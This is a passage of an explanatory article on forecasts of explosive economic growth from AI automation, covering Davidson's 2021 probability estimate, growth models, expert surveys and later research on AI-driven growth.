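Davidson used 0.67, and the reviewer's 50% corresponds to about 0.37. In the formula, people stay in their old jobs. If the workers and machines freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks, each gain would double.

By the end of their exchange, Jones and Davidson disagreed less. Jones still thought that sustained 30% growth was very extreme, since a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times, but he found a limited period, such as a decade, "more plausible". Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires only a limited period.

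### What later work changes

The fullest follow-up is Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), from the research group Epoch AI. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Open Philanthropy supported their work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate whether growth could become explosive if technology stands still and society simply builds more AI workers and machines. Growth passes 30% if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society saves. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated the cost at the same $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a central guess at how much computation the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, although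 they expected prices to halve about every two and a half years. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

They thought regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth because it would have to hold worldwide for decades. England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s.

Jones and Tonetti are much more cautious about speed. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. They then simulate a future in which AI automates research as well as production, with σ at 0.3 and φ at −2. If machines keep improving at that pace, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those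 in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Neither simulation is a firm forecast. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the authors measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The same kind of problem made Roodman's dates too early.

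Growth explodes much sooner in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity (infinite output in finite time) within six years of full automation of software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere. The two papers may differ partly because they make different assumptions about how hard new ideas are to find. Davidson's 2021 report cited an estimate of φ for machine-learning software of 0.85, far above the economy-wide −2. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, but if it doesn't, growth is slower, as in Jones and Tonetti's scenario.

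Roodman's model holds only under a stricter condition than "AI can replace workers." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. The supply of machine workers must also keep growing. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but accumulating both can give runaway growth because it lets machines take over more and more tasks.

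*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the population argument to AI research itself. Making AI more efficient lets the same hardware run more automated researchers, which has the same effect as population growth. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and more capable AI alone can't sustain an acceleration. If some research tasks still need people, growth slows as those people become the limit.

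## Forecasts of steady growth, the case for ignorance, and Davidson's probability

Most economists who forecast world growth to 2100 expect output per person to rise by about 2% a year, and they don't use anything like Roodman's model. Their methods put almost no probability on 30% growth. Davidson found three such methods behind these forecasts. He thinks the least technical one, asking experts, is the hardest to dismiss.

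### Three ways to forecast 2100

Statistical forecasters take income per person since 1900 or later, filter out business cycles and project the slower movements forward. The models Davidson studied have the form

g_t = μ + u_t

Here g_t is growth in year t, μ is a constant, and u_t is a deviation that can last for some time but averages zero in the long run. The two forecasts he examined put average growth to 2100 at about 2%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above that average.

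That result follows from the form of the equation, which has no term for acceleration, so no data could make it forecast any. Growth can explode in such a model only if μ has been enormous since 1900 and u_t has happened to cancel it the whole time. Davidson suspects that a version with a term for acceleration, fitted to the same modern data, would still give explosive growth a small probability, but not such an absurdly small one.

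Other forecasters use a growth model in which output is Y = A K^α L^β. They let technology A grow at its average rate since 1900, take labor L from United Nations population projections, and calculate capital K year by year from investment and depreciation. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last, so in the long run income per person grows only as fast as technology, at a rate the forecaster has fixed in advance. More elaborate versions model each country separately and let poorer ones catch up. They typically give growth in income per person of 1–3% a year.

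Experts can allow for things that the equations leave out. In 2018, Christensen and colleagues published the most systematic survey of experts Davidson could find. A panel of peers nominated the experts. Each gave 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for average yearly growth in world output per person until 2100. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. Davidson thinks it improbable that any expert gave explosive growth a 9% chance, though the answers don't rule it out. The fitted normal distribution gives explosive growth a probability far below 1%.

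The survey is an indirect test of whether experts expect explosive growth, because it asked for average growth over eight decades. Seventy years of 2% growth and ten years of 30% growth average about 5.1% a year. (This calculation is not Davidson's.) So an expert could have thought one explosive decade more than 10% likely and still given a 90th percentile below 6%. This adds little support for explosive growth, though, because the combined distribution gives only about a 0.3% chance of an average above 5.1%.

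Davidson objects that the statistical forecasts and the growth models use only data from after 1900, often after 1950, and assume that growth won't accelerate. They may work well if this century resembles the last one, but they can't measure the chance that it won't. He criticizes the survey less, and calls expert opinion the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth.

Davidson offers some reasons to discount the experts' forecasts. The experts saw growth figures for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the topic without being an expert. People asked for a range also tend to make it too narrow. This suggests that the experts underestimated the chance of extreme growth, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed with Davidson if asked about AI.

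### Looking for early signs

If growth were about to explode, some part of the economy should already be growing very fast, as manufacturing did before the industrial revolution showed up in national output. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs using seven tests, which he derived from the hypothesis that productivity growth in information technology would eventually drive an explosion. The tests concern productivity, real wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. On American data, five tests pointed away from an explosion. The other two pointed towards one, but the trends were so slow that simple extrapolation puts it around 2100. Data on the IT sector alone were slightly more favourable to an explosion, but still did not suggest one for several decades.

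Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 because of this work, but kept his probability for 2050–2100 about the same. He would expect signs of explosive growth to appear in machine learning before they appear in national statistics, and he cited a forecast that the deep learning market would grow by 42% a year from 2017 to 2023. He admits that many small sectors grow that fast and never matter to the world economy. Nordhaus's figures run only to 2014, so we can't learn much from them about AI systems built since.

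### Why growth might slow down instead

Davidson expected economic theory to explain why growth has been so steady, but studying it made him less confident that growth will stay steady. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth is constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In growth theory's equation for ideas, dA/dt = A^φ X, with research effort X held fixed, technology grows at a constant rate only if φ is exactly 1. Growth explodes if φ is slightly higher and fades towards zero if it is slightly lower. Nobody has a good reason why φ should be exactly 1.

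Semi-endogenous growth models avoid this problem by letting research effort grow. When φ is below 1 and research effort grows at rate n, the growth of technology settles at

n / (1 − φ)

With φ at −2, technology grows a third as fast as research effort. For example, if effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3%, and if growth in effort slows to 1%, technology growth slows to about 0.3%. This fits the last 80 years, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew at a constant rate. But the United Nations projects much slower population growth this century, and the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever.

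Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to this kind of theory being the explanation of modern growth. The main alternative in his report is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth constant. That model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would make output go to infinity. Davidson found both implications implausible, though the model made him think steady growth was slightly more likely.

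So without advanced AI, his most likely forecast is a slowdown, and he doesn't regard 2% growth as a safe default between two extremes.

### What follows from ignorance

People who accept the ignorance story trust neither side. They can't explain the long acceleration or the steady growth since 1900, so they can't say whether either pattern will continue.

Davidson argues that readers who doubt Roodman's model should become uncertain about future growth rather than confident that it will stay steady. Someone who prefers Garfinkel's view, that growth rose in one slow step around the industrial revolution, still needs a reason to think there won't be another step. Being unable to imagine what would cause one isn't a good reason, because people in 1600 couldn't have imagined factories and railways either.

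The economist Robin Hanson took the step view. His 2000 paper described history as a sequence of modes, each with its own constant growth rate. One mode began with farming around 10,000 BCE and another with industry around 1700. He tentatively predicted from the pattern of past transitions that by 2100 a new mode would begin in which the world economy would double every two weeks or faster. Davidson thinks there are too few transitions to support such a forecast, and says people who accept Hanson's history should adopt the ignorance story.

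This is a good argument against ruling out explosive growth, but a poor guide to how likely it is. If we count one transition since farming began, that is one in about 120 centuries, which makes the chance of another before 2100 less than 1%. If we count by doublings of world output instead, the chance is about 20%, because Roodman's data show about 15 doublings since 10,000 BCE and growth of 3% would add three or four more by 2100. Both estimates are rough, neither is Davidson's, and a new transition might stop well short of 30% growth. Someone ignorant of the causes has no way to choose between the two estimates.

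Ignorance about ancient growth also leaves less evidence for an explosion. Garfinkel doubts the ancient data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concludes that there is "less reason to anticipate a future explosion" than one might have supposed. That seems right, since anyone who expected an explosion because of the long acceleration should find it less likely once the acceleration is in doubt.

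Davidson says that anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth must reject every theory on which it is plausible. That is a fair standard for ruling it out, but a sceptic can conclude that explosive growth is unlikely from moderate doubts about several steps in the argument, as Davidson's own calculation shows.

### How Davidson reached 30%

Davidson's best guess for the probability of explosive growth was about 30%. For this estimate he defined explosive growth more strictly than elsewhere, as output *per person* growing by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. He reached the figure by multiplying a series of probabilities that he had judged himself.

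1. **Will AI arrive in time?** He asked about a "virtual worker", AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He thought such AI would soon lead to the necessary robots. Growth might then take a few decades to reach 30%, so he set the deadline at 2080 and put the chance of meeting it at 45%.
2. **Would such AI tend to cause explosive growth?** He started from the 80% weight he gave to idea-based theories, in which research drives growth. He raised this to 90% because some rival theories also predict an explosion, then cut it back to 80% in case none of the theories works once machines can replace people.
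3. **Would an unforeseen bottleneck stop it?** He put this at 25%, which leaves 75%. He had done very little research on it.
4. **Could growth explode without such AI?** He gave this 2%, to cover unknown causes and technologies such as running human minds on computers, and said 5–10% would also be reasonable.

The total is

0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

which he rounded to 30%. He gave about 8% to a long period of growth between 5% and 30%, about 25% to growth staying in its recent range, and about 40% to growth near or below the bottom of that range. (The rounded figures add up to 103%.)

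In the main text of his report, Davidson gives only "> 10%", which combines a chance above 30% that the AI arrives with a chance above one third that growth then explodes. He regarded that lower bound as robust, and the 30% as not robust at all. He wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

This calculation uses no dates from Roodman's model or the growth multiplier model, so the result would be the same if the median in Roodman's model were 2030 or 2130 instead of 2043. Long-run history enters only at the second step, through the 80% weight on idea-based theories. Davidson favors those theories partly because they explain the long acceleration, but also because they explain steady growth since 1900 and because studies of modern growth attribute most of it to technology.

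To estimate how much the history matters, suppose a reader discards it and lowers the weight on idea-based theories from 80% to 60%. If the adjustments keep the same proportions as Davidson's, the probability at the second step falls from 80% to about 71%, and the overall probability falls from 28% to 25%.

The 45% matters much more. It is roughly a weighted average of the probabilities from three sources. Davidson gave a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's framework, which forecasts when the computing power for transformative AI will become affordable. He read it more cautiously than she did, at 50% by 2080. He gave weights of about 0.15 each to surveys of AI researchers (45%) and his own earlier report on AI timelines (15%).

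A sceptic could defensibly assign a 30% probability to the AI arriving, 40% to its tending to cause explosive growth and 40% to there being no bottleneck. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance of explosive growth, or 6% including the chance that something else causes it.

### Newer evidence on the inputs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 and asked them the question that Christensen and colleagues hadn't. The questionnaire took eight hours on average and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. That is at least as demanding a standard as Davidson's virtual worker.

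The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for American growth in 2045–2049 was 3.5% a year under that scenario, compared with 2.5% overall. The typical economist's 90th percentile was 7%. The survey's AI experts forecast 5.3%, with a 90th percentile of 9.3%, still far below 30%.

This is evidence against the idea that economists hadn't thought about AI. But the survey is limited as evidence about explosive growth. It covers one country and stops at 2050. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the economists' probabilities, so the pooled results can't distinguish 12% growth from 30%. Most of the economists they invited didn't take part, and only two of the 69 participants came from the group chosen for being well known.

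*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons. They pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centers, and ageing populations. Several said that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Davidson's reply to Benjamin Jones, about an economist in 1600, also applies to this last point.

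Forecasts of the AI itself have moved the other way. Karger and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and others in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at all tasks. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark wrote that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a less advanced model. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. Even people who expect slow progress now give dates well before 2080. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu put human-level AI at 2045 or later, but still expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two.

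Davidson's 45% therefore looks too low today. His 60% for what happens after the AI arrives is as disputed as ever. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, said 10–20%, even with AI deployed throughout the economy and a bar of about 20% growth for a decade. The table puts the middle of Clancy's range and Davidson's figure into Davidson's sum:

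| Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Total if explosive growth then has a 15% chance (Clancy) | Total if it has a 60% chance (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Davidson's earlier report) | 4% | 11% |
| 45% (Davidson in 2021) | 8% | 28% |
| 90% (Cotra's high estimate) | 14% | 54% |

As the AI becomes more certain, the choice of column changes the result by more percentage points. Karger and colleagues found the same thing among their respondents, who disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

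Davidson had hardly researched the bottleneck step, but some recent work addresses it. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast from July 2026, the physicist Damon Binder describes using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labor were free. He gets a doubling roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. That weakens the claim that materials and machinery alone would hold growth below 30%. The estimate doesn't give a probability that labor will become free or that people will let such an economy grow.

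Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, told Pethokoukis in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D* that he still holds the theory behind his 2021 report. His newer work is about how fast change could happen once AI restores the feedback loop between output and labor. In 2021 he allowed decades between the virtual worker and 30% growth, and called that conservative. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that automated research could speed up AI progress despite diminishing returns.

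In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labor, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the argument that the physical economy could double every week, twice as fast as the slowest pace Hanson forecasts, and how natural resources would limit growth.
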